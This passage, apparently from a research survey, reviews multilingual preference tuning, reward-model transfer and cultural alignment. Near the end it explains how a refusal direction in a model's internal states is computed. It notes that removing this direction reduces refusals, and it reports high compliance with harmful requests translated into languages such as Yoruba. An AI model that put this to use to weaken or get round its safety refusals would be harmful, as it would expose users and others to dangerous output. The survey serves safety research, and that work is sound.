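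Switching languages does not explain the fall in toxicity, because Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only the continuations in the prompt's language. But because of the switching, a team could see toxicity fall and miss that many users can no longer read the model's output. The researchers recommend detoxifying in the target language, particularly where pretraining data is scarce. A less expensive first step would be to tune on the English pairs and measure language confusion before and after.

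### Helpfulness in Finnish

Most preference data covers whether an answer is correct, complete and clear, a broader quality than harmlessness. The best direct comparisons of English and target-language preference pairs for teaching this quality come from Finland.

Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, tuned Poro 34B, a model trained from scratch on English, Finnish and code. They used Poro itself to translate 7,221 English preference pairs into Finnish and kept 6,037 after cleaning. Before DPO, the model followed 34.5% of the instructions in a Finnish version of IFEval. DPO on the English pairs raised this to 36.7%, on the Finnish pairs to 36.0% and on both together to 37.8%. The test has 510 prompts, so differences of a point or so are too small to rank the three datasets.

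The next Finnish project, Poro 2, adapts Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) compared several preference sets on the 8B model. Training on the English part of HelpSteer3, a public set, worked about as well as training on both that part and its Finnish translation, and they used only the English pairs in the final models. The table shows the scores before and after preference tuning. In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judges open-ended answers. If the question is in Finnish and the answer is not, the answer gets the lowest mark or loses automatically.

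| Test | Finnish: before / after | English: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval (%) | 64.7 / 66.5 | 79.7 / 79.3 |
| 8B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.92 / 6.75 | 7.07 / 7.33 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval (%) | 16.8 / 28.9 | 29.7 / 35.3 |
| 70B, IFEval (%) | 70.1 / 70.8 | 89.5 / 86.0 |
| 70B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.20 / 7.77 | 8.03 / 8.41 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval (%) | 30.7 / 42.0 | 43.2 / 49.8 |

Preference tuning on English data improved the Finnish answers more than the English ones, probably because the Finnish answers had more room to improve. The gains were large when GPT-4o judged the answers and small when a program checked them, so the tuning mostly changed how GPT-4o rated the answers.

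Two circumstances limit what other teams can infer. Poro 2 had already learned from about 650,000 Finnish requests with Finnish answers, so the English pairs refined a model that already replied in Finnish. The Finnish pairs in both projects were also machine translations of the English ones, with the same judgements in worse prose. The fact that they added little does not show that judgements from Finnish speakers would add nothing.

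### More languages in the data

Multilingual preference pairs had a clear advantage in a larger experiment. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tuned Aya 23 8B, a model trained for 23 languages but not yet on preferences. They compared tuning on pairs in English alone, in five languages (English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese) and in all 23.

They also compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, with RLOO, an online method. In RLOO, the model writes new answers during training, a reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the others for the same request.

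GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's on 200 requests per language. The table gives the tuned model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. "Unseen" languages have no pairs in the training data.

| Training pairs | DPO: English / all 23 / unseen | RLOO: English / all 23 / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 18.5 / 2.7 / 2.0 | 9.0 / 7.5 / 7.3 |
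| 5 languages, 50,000 | 22.0 / 4.7 / 3.8 | 25.0 / 18.6 / 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 / 9.9 / none | 16.0 / 16.0 / none |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 / 11.2 / none | 18.0 / 16.4 / none |

With DPO, training on English preference pairs produced a large gain in English and almost none in other languages. With RLOO, replacing four fifths of the English data with four other languages more than doubled the gain in the 18 languages still absent from the training data. Training on a few varied languages can therefore help many others. The English results come from only 200 requests and are noisy. Both methods largely preserved general ability, with the average score on a multilingual version of MMLU staying within 0.3 points of the original 48.2%.

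The way the multilingual pairs were built probably explains part of their advantage. For each non-English request, a multilingual model wrote one answer directly in that language, and the other was a machine translation of an English answer. The reward model rated the translation worse in 91% of cases. These pairs therefore trained the model to be helpful and also to avoid the stiffness of translated text, which English pairs cannot teach.

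This may also help explain why the study's results differ from those of the Finnish one, where both answers in each Finnish pair were translations, so the pairs lacked this contrast. The β values also differed greatly. Dang and colleagues used 0.5 for DPO, while Poro 2 used 0.01, which constrained changes to the Finnish model far less. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

### A reward model can cross languages too

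A team can transfer a reward model between languages instead of a tuned model's preferences. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a model in another. They tested this on summarization in six languages and conversation in three. Some tests used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

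Human raters preferred the improved answers to the originals, in the best cases more than 70% of the time. For summaries, best-of-n with a reward model trained in another language won 58.8% of comparisons judged by a larger model, across all 30 pairings of different languages. With a reward model trained on translated ratings, it won 57.5%. Reusing one reward model is thus slightly better than translating its training data into each language, and much less work. English was often the best source language.

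A reward model trained on another language sometimes beat one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models accidentally learn to score particular words highly, which a model writing in the same language can exploit. A model writing in German rarely uses the English words that an English reward model scores highly. The paper's direct evidence for this is weak because word counts predicted scores almost as well across languages (63% of the variation) as within a language (65%).

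*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. The researchers translated 20,000 English requests into six European languages and had the model being tuned write 64 answers to each request in each language. A reward model built on the multilingual Qwen3 8B, but trained only on English preferences, scored the answers. Each DPO pair used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one.

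The method can still work if the reward model gives Danish answers lower scores overall, because DPO needs only the right order among answers to the same request. EuroLLM 9B and a 3B Aya model gained little on standard tests but never lost more than 1.3 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered scores by up to 11.3 points. Both judge models rated the tuned EuroLLM's open-ended answers above the original's in all seven languages. Separate versions for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also beat the original, which is the closest any of these reward-model studies comes to low-resource languages. However, all four languages use the Latin alphabet, and no person rated the answers.

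Zhang and colleagues also ran the same procedure on English requests alone. The figures are point changes in EuroLLM's average score on each language's tests.

| Language of the training data | Danish | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| The language tested | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.2 |

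They read this as a benefit of target-language data, which did better in four of the six. But its average advantage depends on Italian, which had only three tests. Without Italian, English data did slightly better. For major European languages, then, these results agree with the Finnish finding that English pairs are about as good as translated data.

Reward models built for English can fail in other languages. Zosa and colleagues used ArmoRM, an English-oriented reward model, to select Finnish answers for Poro 2's instruction tuning, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly selected answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested an English-trained reward model on preferences from three Reddit forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. It picked the preferred answer 57 to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reward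 model in *CroCo* reached 88% over 23 languages on a different test. The figures are not comparable, because Reddit users' choices are probably harder to predict, but high accuracy on one set of pairs does not guarantee high accuracy on another.

In Dang and colleagues' largest RLOO run, quality fell sharply after half a pass through the data. They suspect that in some languages the model had learned to produce answers that the reward model scored too highly. Training on a fixed set of preference pairs at least lets a team inspect the judgements first. Native speakers could compare two or three hundred pairs of answers, and the team could check how often the reward model's preferences match theirs.

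### English judgements, Norwegian sentences

Training on translated answers can make a model's own prose sound translated, so the safest way to use English preferences may be to keep both English and translated text out of the training answers. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried this for Norwegian in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*.

They started from an 11B base model with extensive Norwegian pretraining and trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to reply to requests. They then gave it translated requests and had it write eight Norwegian answers to each. The chat model Mistral Nemo scored these with the help of a good English answer, which the model being trained never saw, and the training favoured the higher-scoring ones. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on Norwegian translations of those English answers.

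Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of responses for fluency alone. They preferred the model trained on its own answers to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and to the judge model in 91.8%. In further tests with eight different judge models, the trained model's automatic fluency score stayed between 92 and 94%. The judges' own scores ranged from 39 to 84%, so a model can apparently recognise a good Norwegian answer without being able to write one.

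Samuel and colleagues found that translating just the 1,000 opening conversations into Norwegian lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0%. With the English versions, the model answered in English more often at first, but this tendency disappeared within 50 training steps because the training that followed was in Norwegian. DPO on English pairs includes no such training, which may be why it left Llama 3.1 more prone to switch languages.

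The recipe needs a base model that already writes the language well, which Norwegian had. For a language with a few million words of clean text, the model's own answers may be full of mistakes, and rewarding the best of them will not teach the model grammar it didn't learn in pretraining.

### Which preferences need native data

English preference pairs are a reasonable default for reducing abusive replies and making answers more accurate and complete, if the model already replies competently in the target language. A clear explanation of photosynthesis has much the same qualities in English and Finnish, and the model components that produce insults seem to be partly shared between languages.

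Training a model to choose the right language and write it naturally requires target-language text, but people don't necessarily have to judge every preference pair. The model's own answers can be enough if its pretraining was good and they are ranked by a reward model that the team has checked in that language. Pairing a directly written answer with a translated one is another way to create preference data with little human annotation. A team working in Hausa could build several thousand of these pairs automatically and have annotators judge only those whose ranking is doubtful.

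The evidence for transfer barely covers manners, humour and local taboos. Dang and colleagues took their test requests from a set whose makers had deliberately left out culturally specific questions, and Li and colleagues did not examine culture-specific toxicity separately. If Nigerian and American readers would choose different answers, translating the American choice into Hausa only reproduces the American preference. Preferences of this kind therefore need local judges, as does much cultural tuning.

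Whether refusals of dangerous requests transfer between languages also needs separate evidence. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies found limited transfer of such refusals, even to Chinese. A model that has stopped producing insults in Korean may still explain in Korean how to build a weapon, so a low toxicity score does not replace safety preference data and safety tests in the target language.

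## Tuning a model to a culture, and whether the gains carry over

Cultural tuning concerns what people in a particular society know, do and think, and each of these needs its own data and tests. A cultural fact has a right answer, such as which dish people eat at a certain festival. A social norm is about how to behave, such as whether a guest should refuse a second helping before accepting it, and it may vary with the guest's age or region. A model that names the dish correctly can still give the guest bad advice. Values, as measured by surveys, are opinions about matters such as religion, family and trust. People in the same country disagree about these, so a model must reproduce the spread of their answers to represent them well.

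### Fluent Dutch, American values

Better skill in a language does not reliably make a model reflect local values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model, in each language and without naming a country, to imagine surveying ten people about a topic. GPT-3.5 classified every imagined answer as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the real survey.

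One study tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values less well. The strongest correlations were only about 0.4.

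Consistency predicted cultural alignment better than language skill did. A model is consistent if it takes similar stances when the same topic is worded differently. All six models were less consistent than resampled groups of real respondents, so some of what looks like a cultural gap is noise. The remaining gap often favoured American values. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values when answering in Dutch, and three were closer to American than to Danish values in Danish, but none showed this bias in Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues also tried Llama and Mistral models but excluded them because they answered in English or did not follow the instructions consistently.

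Training that helps a model share knowledge between languages can make its answers less suited to the local culture. A question about the percentage of water in the human body should get the same answer in every language, but the right emergency phone number depends on the country. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, trained the base version of Gemma 12B with several methods that make it handle different languages more similarly. They then tested it in six languages on general academic questions and on questions about everyday local life with the country's name removed.

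Instruction tuning on translated English conversations raised the general score by 0.9 points and harmed local answers the least. A method related to DPO, which trains the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question, raised the general score by 1.9 points but lowered the local score by 3.4. Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model, since both scores improved when fixed vectors were added to its internal states, in the middle layers for general knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. This did not remove the trade-off. A team that trains on translated instructions can check for this loss by asking the model local questions, without naming the country, before and after training.

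### Rated answers from China, Japan and the Arab world

The most direct way to teach a model norms is to have local people judge answers. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and 31,700 answers that native speakers rated from 1 to 10. The questions cover named things such as foods and places, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and "literacy", which includes proverbs and slang.

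General instruction data supplied little cultural material. Only 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples in the Aya collection were about culture. People notice their own customs when they arrive somewhere that lacks them, so to find more questions about norms and everyday habits, Guo and colleagues had native speakers who had lived abroad look through online posts about culture shock for ideas.

They paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question and used the pairs to train four chat models with DPO. The training set had 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions. The table gives average scores out of 10 on 150 other questions per culture. GPT-4o marked each answer against a human reference answer.

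| Model | Chinese: before / after | Arabic: before / after | Japanese: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 / 7.61 | 4.61 / 5.06 | 3.78 / 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 / 6.89 | 5.33 / 5.84 | 5.09 / 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 / 4.88 | 3.30 / 3.86 | 2.63 / 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 / 3.61 | 2.11 / 2.38 | 2.34 / 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with weak starting scores hardly improve. This is true of Mistral but not of Llama, which had the second-lowest starting score and the largest gain for every culture. The 29% that the paper reports as its largest improvement comes from Llama's gain in Chinese.

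There is more support for the narrower claim that preference tuning cannot supply facts the model lacks. After tuning, Mistral's score for named Chinese things fell from 3.03 to 2.43, and Qwen's for named Arab things fell from 4.65 to 4.55. Llama's largest gains in Chinese were in opinions and everyday commonsense, which each rose by more than 1.6 points, while literacy rose by 0.7. These figures are rough because each category has only 30 test questions. Llama probably contained more knowledge about China than its answers showed before tuning. If so, a low starting score is a poor reason to rule out a model.

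Training on plain text improves a model that knows little about a culture much more than preference tuning does. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that were further pretrained and instruction-tuned in Japanese. On the Japanese questions, the Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.69, against 2.63 for the original. DPO on the CARE data then raised this to 6.01, above the 5.82 of the unadapted Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemma, the Japanese training added 1.4 points and DPO added another 0.1.

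Some of the gain also seems to come from preference tuning in general. A translated set of ordinary preference pairs, about truthfulness and helpfulness, raised Llama's Arabic score to 3.88, level with the cultural pairs, though the cultural set was about a third the size. In Chinese, the ordinary pairs brought the score only to 4.16, compared with 4.88 for the cultural pairs.

### Foreign questions and unwritten customs

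Guo and colleagues also tested whether training on questions about other cultures helps. They tuned Llama on three sets of pairs of equal size, one about the local culture, one about foreign cultures, and one split evenly between the two. The mixed set gave the best scores on questions about the local culture in both Chinese and Arabic.

The size of this benefit is unclear because the paper explains the same figures in two ways. Its introduction attributes the rises from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic to mixing cultures. The section on the experiment attributes them to adding native pairs to the foreign ones. If the second account is right, tuning on questions about other countries had already raised Llama's Chinese score from 3.78 to 4.69, most of the way to its best. Llama would then have learned mainly how to answer cultural questions, and much less about China.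 In Arabic, though, the foreign pairs would have lowered its score from 3.30 to 2.98.

Models generally scored higher on questions in the native language than on their English translations. The gap was clearest in Chinese and on literacy questions, and smaller on everyday commonsense questions.

A comparison with web search suggests why. Chinese speakers could answer all of the commonsense questions and 96% of those about norms without looking anything up, but the best page among Google's top ten results averaged 2.9 out of 10 on commonsense and 2.7 on norms. On literacy, speakers could answer 56% of the questions unaided, and the best page averaged 6.5. People explain old proverbs in writing but rarely record what everyone around them already knows. On norms and commonsense, searches in English found better material than searches in the native language, presumably because foreigners ask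 about things locals take for granted, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket includes the trailers.

A large collection of Hausa text may therefore contain little about Hausa manners. A team can fill this gap by asking emigrants, returned students and foreign residents what surprised them, then having people who live in the country check the answers.

### When Arabic instructions improved the English answers

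Countries that share a language can still differ greatly in culture. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArabPref, which covers all 22 members of the Arab League. Each of its 31,060 training pairs contrasts a preferred and a discouraged behaviour in one country. The preferred response about alcohol, for example, reflects strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, restriction to certain venues in Jordan, and a fairly relaxed attitude in Lebanon. Half of the pairs are in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that the countries share.

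Gemini 2.5 Flash turned travel blogs, official travel advice and an existing English collection into pairs. Such sources describe the customs a visitor needs to know, which are only some of the customs residents follow. Native speakers, almost all living in the country concerned, checked the test data. Annotators rejected 15% of the English candidates, which suggests that training on generated cultural data without checking it is risky.

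Liang and colleagues compared this data with the Arabic part of CARE and with PALM, a set of Arabic instructions and answers curated by native speakers. They tested Llama, Qwen and Jais, a model built for Arabic. GPT-4o scored the models' written answers from 1 to 5 for cultural fit, general quality and literacy, and the table gives the average of the three scores.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: English / Arabic | Qwen 2.5 7B: English / Arabic | Jais 7B: English / Arabic |
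|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 / 3.15 | 3.69 / 3.98 | 3.74 / 3.54 |
| PALM, SFT | 3.91 / 3.58 | 4.29 / 3.52 | 3.49 / 3.47 |
| CARE, DPO | 3.92 / 3.30 | 4.30 / 4.11 | 4.18 / 3.71 |
| ArabPref, DPO | 3.78 / 3.59 | 4.41 / 4.02 | 4.53 / 4.31 |
| ArabPref and CARE, DPO | 3.91 / 3.69 | 4.18 / 4.25 | 4.60 / 4.34 |
| ArabPref and CARE, SFT | 4.04 / 3.26 | 4.58 / 3.57 | 4.62 / 4.43 |

Training Qwen on PALM's Arabic instructions unexpectedly raised its English score from 3.69 to 4.29 and lowered its Arabic score from 3.98 to 3.52. Supervised fine-tuning on ArabPref and CARE together had a similar effect, but DPO on the same data raised both scores.

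Similarly, in the CARE experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40, while DPO raised it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the wording of the answers, so it may replace the model's good Arabic or Chinese prose with something plainer. In English, the model would keep its own wording and could still pick up some of the content. Neither study tested this explanation, and the same PALM data helped Llama in both languages. Still, a team whose model already writes the target language well should try preference tuning first.

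The models' scores for written answers also changed without similar changes in their ability to recognise the right answer. Liang and colleagues tested recognition with 992 multiple-choice questions in each language, whose wrong options include the opposite behaviour and customs from other Arab countries. The training data excluded the combinations of country and topic used in these questions. After training on PALM, Qwen's written answers improved in English and got worse in Arabic, but its multiple-choice accuracy showed no clear change, going from 63.3% to 63.0% in English and from 57.6% to 56.9% in Arabic. DPO on ArabPref raised Jais's score for written Arabic from 3.54 to 4.31, but its multiple-choice accuracy in Arabic only from 39.4% to 40.2%.

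The best combination for Qwen, DPO on ArabPref and CARE together, added 5.3 points of accuracy in English and 1.1 in Arabic. The larger Qwen3 32B, with no cultural tuning, scored 73.9% in English and 71.4% in Arabic, compared with 68.6% and 58.7% for the tuned 7B model. If a team can run a larger model, switching to it may improve cultural knowledge more than tuning a small one.

When Liang and colleagues trained on only the English or only the Arabic half of the ArabPref preference pairs, the English half gave slightly better Arabic answers in all three models. Qwen, for example, scored 4.10 with the English half and 3.96 with the Arabic half. Llama and Jais did best with both halves, though this also doubled the number of pairs. The Arabic pairs were translated from English, so the comparison does not show how well pairs originally written in Arabic would work.

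### Twelve examples from one country

A model that learns from Egyptian examples may also improve on questions about the United Arab Emirates, which has far less text online. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 3,200 statements on everyday life in 13 Arab countries, each with one culturally correct ending and two wrong ones. They gave a model 12 examples from a single country and tested it on all 13.

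Their main training method was DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization), a variant of DPO for very small datasets. The model first trains directly on the 12 examples. It then answers the same prompts itself, and DPO trains it to prefer the examples to its own answers. Every ten steps the model writes new answers, so that it keeps learning from its current mistakes. The whole run takes 40 steps. For comparison, the researchers also put the same 12 examples in the prompt without training the model.

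They scored the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the three endings and the model picks a letter. In the completion test, the prompt leaves out the endings, and the model is correct if it gives the right ending the highest probability. The table gives the original accuracy in per cent and the average change in points over the 13 source countries. ALLaM and SILMA are models built for Arabic.

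| Model | Multiple choice: original / DITTO / examples in prompt | Completion: original / DITTO / examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.7 / +17.6 / +17.7 | 32.9 / +0.3 / +2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6 / +22.8 / +3.6 | 32.5 / +0.7 / +3.2 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9 / +0.1 / −14.9 | 36.4 / −1.3 / +3.5 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8 / +1.1 / +0.5 | 32.4 / +0.5 / +1.2 |

Almheiri and colleagues interpret the large multiple-choice gains as cultural knowledge transferring from one Arab country to others. But guessing among three options gives 33.3% accuracy, so Gemma 2 started almost at chance, and its completion accuracy stayed near chance with DITTO.

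### Culture or answer format

As in the Basque experiments, a low multiple-choice score can reflect missing knowledge or trouble with the format, such as favouring one letter whatever the question. Twelve examples are enough to teach a model to choose between A, B and C, but very few for teaching it the customs of 13 countries.

Several details favour the second explanation. Only Qwen and Gemma 2, the two models with low starting scores, gained much. With DITTO, Qwen rose to about 69%, close to where the Arabic models began. The country the examples came from made little difference to Qwen's accuracy, which ranged from 66.8% with Libyan examples to 70.6% with Sudanese ones. Using 100 examples instead of 12 gave an average of 70.7%, though on a slightly different set of test questions. For Gemma 2, twelve examples about food alone raised accuracy by 27.7 points on average, more than examples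 spread over all twelve topics did.

Examples from outside the Arab world worked about as well. After training with DITTO on 12 examples from the United States, Qwen scored 69.9% on the Arab questions, against an average of 69.2% after Arab examples. With examples from the Indonesian provinces of Aceh and Papua, it scored 67.2%. ALLaM did better after American examples (73.3%) than after the average Arab set (70.0%). The researchers note that 7 of the 12 American examples did not conflict with Arab customs or were specific to the United States, but this hardly explains how a model could learn Arab customs from them. The researchers did not run this comparison on Gemma 2, the model that had gained most.

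Measurements inside the network show a similar pattern. Almheiri and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from Qwen's internal states which country a question was about. After Qwen was trained on examples from the United Arab Emirates, this became easier only for questions about the Emirates, yet Qwen answered questions about all the countries more accurately.

The completion test is too weak to settle the matter. The Arabic models scored about 70% on multiple choice but close to chance on completion, so the test can evidently fail to detect knowledge of many of the answers. The probability a model gives an ending depends on the ending's length and wording as well as its truth. Adding examples to the prompt raised completion accuracy by 1 to 4 points in every model, which may reflect some real cultural transfer. The examples may also have taught something in between, such as preferring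 a specific local habit to a generic answer.

For Qwen and Gemma 2, format is still the more likely explanation for most of the gain. A simple control would be to train on 12 Arabic multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject, such as chemistry. If accuracy rises as much, the cultural content added little. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar control in its study of Arabic idioms and proverbs, comparing cultural training data with general Arabic data. A model that has only become better at answering multiple-choice questions won't give better advice to someone who asks how to behave at a Jordanian funeral.

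### More agreement, fewer opinions

Tuning a model on survey answers can bring it closer to a population's typical answer but lose the variety of opinion within that population. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. In the test, a model answered survey questions in English as a specific person, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

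They measured the similarity between two answers, a and b, to a question with k ordered options as

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1).

For questions whose options have no order, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real respondents. Diversity is the average dissimilarity (1 − similarity) between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100.

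Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points and reduced diversity in all six models. Diversity fell from 24.5 to 3.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.2 to 5.1 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 37.9 among the real respondents. Llama chose the most common human answer 41.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 56.5% afterwards, more often than people did (50.0%).

Agreement can rise while variety falls. Suppose 60% of a group say yes to a question, 40% say no, and nothing in the descriptions shows who thinks what. A model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of the people, while one that answers yes 60% of the time, at random, agrees with only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. A team that optimises agreement alone will therefore choose the first model, which never gives the minority's answer.

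The tuned models did not always choose the majority view, either. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Always answering "somewhat" would have been closer to the real responses by the similarity formula. Tuning can also reduce alignment with particular groups. For one Nigerian persona, alignment fell across all the model families, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6.

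The study tested only supervised fine-tuning, with English prompts and 20 respondents per country, so it does not show whether DPO on rated answers narrows opinions in the same way. Some of the narrowing could also come from how the model's answers are selected. A model that has learned a 60/40 split between yes and no will answer yes every time if it always gives its most probable answer. Recording the probability of every option would show whether the model has lost the minority view or just doesn't output it.

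Free-text answers can avoid the problem because a single answer can describe a disagreement. The CARE reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many do not, and it includes where the dish is most popular. However, Guo and colleagues left out highly sensitive topics, where a model is most likely to present one group's view as everyone's.

Preference data has a related problem. Training a reward model only on the judgements that set a country apart can make it worse at predicting local preferences, even if a general reward model already captures the rest. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested this for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. Models trained only on pairs where local people disagreed with a general reward model predicted local preferences correctly 46.9% of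 the time, which is below chance, compared with 62.1% for models trained on all of a country's pairs.

Their own method keeps the filter but gives less weight to pairs on which the disagreement is extreme. The weight of a pair is

w = min( exp( (r₊ − r₋) / β ), 1 ),

where r₊ and r₋ are the general model's scores for the answer that local people preferred and the one they rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If the general model rates the rejected answer 2 points higher and β is 1, the pair counts for about 14% of a normal one. The tuned version of this method reached 63.4%, only slightly better than using all the data, but with fewer training pairs. The weighting has a cost of its own, since the strongest disagreements may be annotation errors or the points on which a culture differs most. Oh and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on a chat model's answers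 is unknown.

### Trying a prompt before training

Prompting changes no weights, so it cannot cause forgetting, and in several of these comparisons it worked as well as tuning. Guo and colleagues tried two prompts on the untuned models, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one assigning a role. On Chinese questions, the role prompt raised Qwen's score from 7.29 to 7.94, while DPO with an ordinary prompt reached 7.61. The better of the two prompts beat DPO in 5 of the 12 pairings of four models with three cultures. For Llama, DPO scored higher than both prompts in all three cultures.

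Changing the prompt can make a model's answers worse. The role prompt lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, and putting Arab examples in the prompt lowered ALLaM's multiple-choice score by 15 points. Picking the better prompt after seeing the results also slightly overstates how well prompting works. A team can avoid this by choosing its prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

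A soft prompt, which lies between the two approaches, is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the user's text while the model's weights stay frozen. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) trained one each for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. They wanted the model's answers to a questionnaire to produce the same six scores as the country's, including one for individualism. Ordinary training needs a signal for each answer, but these scores are available only after the model has answered every question, so they used an evolutionary search. It keeps seven candidate prompts, combines and randomly alters them, and favours those that bring the six scores closest to the country's.

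The soft prompts came closer to the target than the untuned model in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country, including all four for Llama 3.1 8B. The search optimised for this closeness, so an improvement was likely. On the World Values Survey, which the search had not used, handwritten examples in an ordinary prompt had a smaller error than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 cases. The soft prompts barely changed the larger models' scores on a test of cultural facts, which is further evidence that survey values and factual knowledge need separate tests.

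No single linguistic feature of a dataset reliably predicts how well cultural tuning will work. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how linguistic features of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese training sets related to the cultural performance of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models tuned on them. The features that mattered varied with the model, the language and the test.

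A Hausa team could begin with 300 questions about local life and have the model answer them in writing, first with an ordinary prompt and then with two or three cultural ones. Several people from different regions and age groups would rate the answers. If the answers get facts wrong, the model needs more Hausa text or a way to look things up. If they describe the customs correctly but give unsuitable advice, the ratings can start a preference dataset. Where raters disagree, the team should keep both views and train the model to explain the difference.

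## Whether refusals learned in English hold in low-resource languages

A team adapting a chat model to Tajik or Hausa inherits its developer's safety training, most of which is in English, and needs to know how much of it already works in the new language. Training on English preference data reduced toxic output in many languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies, conclude that English safety training as a whole does not transfer reliably. Researchers still disagree about why. A model may fail to recognise a harmful request in Yoruba, recognise it and answer anyway, or write Yoruba too poorly to either refuse or help.

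### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, researchers average a chat model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers, over a set H of harmful requests and a set S of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (1/|H|) × Σ h(x) for x in H − (1/|S|) × Σ h(x) for x in S.

Here h(x) is the representation of request x at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and r is the refusal direction. It also influences what the model does. Adding it to the representations,

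h′(x) = h(x) + α × r,

makes the model refuse more, with α setting the strength. Removing it makes the model refuse less.

Two languages share a refusal direction if harmful requests shift the model's representations the same way in both. Here is an invented example in which each representation has only two numbers:

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
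| English | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Language A | (1, 6) | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Language B | (3, 2) | (3, 6) | (0, 4) |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In language A, harmful requests shift the representation in the same direction as in English, giving a cosine similarity of 1, but only a quarter as far, which may not be enough to trigger a refusal. In language B, they shift it as far as in English but in a perpendicular direction, so a mechanism that responds to the English direction would not detect the shift.

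### Fourteen languages and one exception

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether real models use the same refusal direction across languages. They translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language. They then gave the models 572 other harmful requests in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to determine whether the model had refused. The table shows the compliance rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, for six of the languages.

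| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
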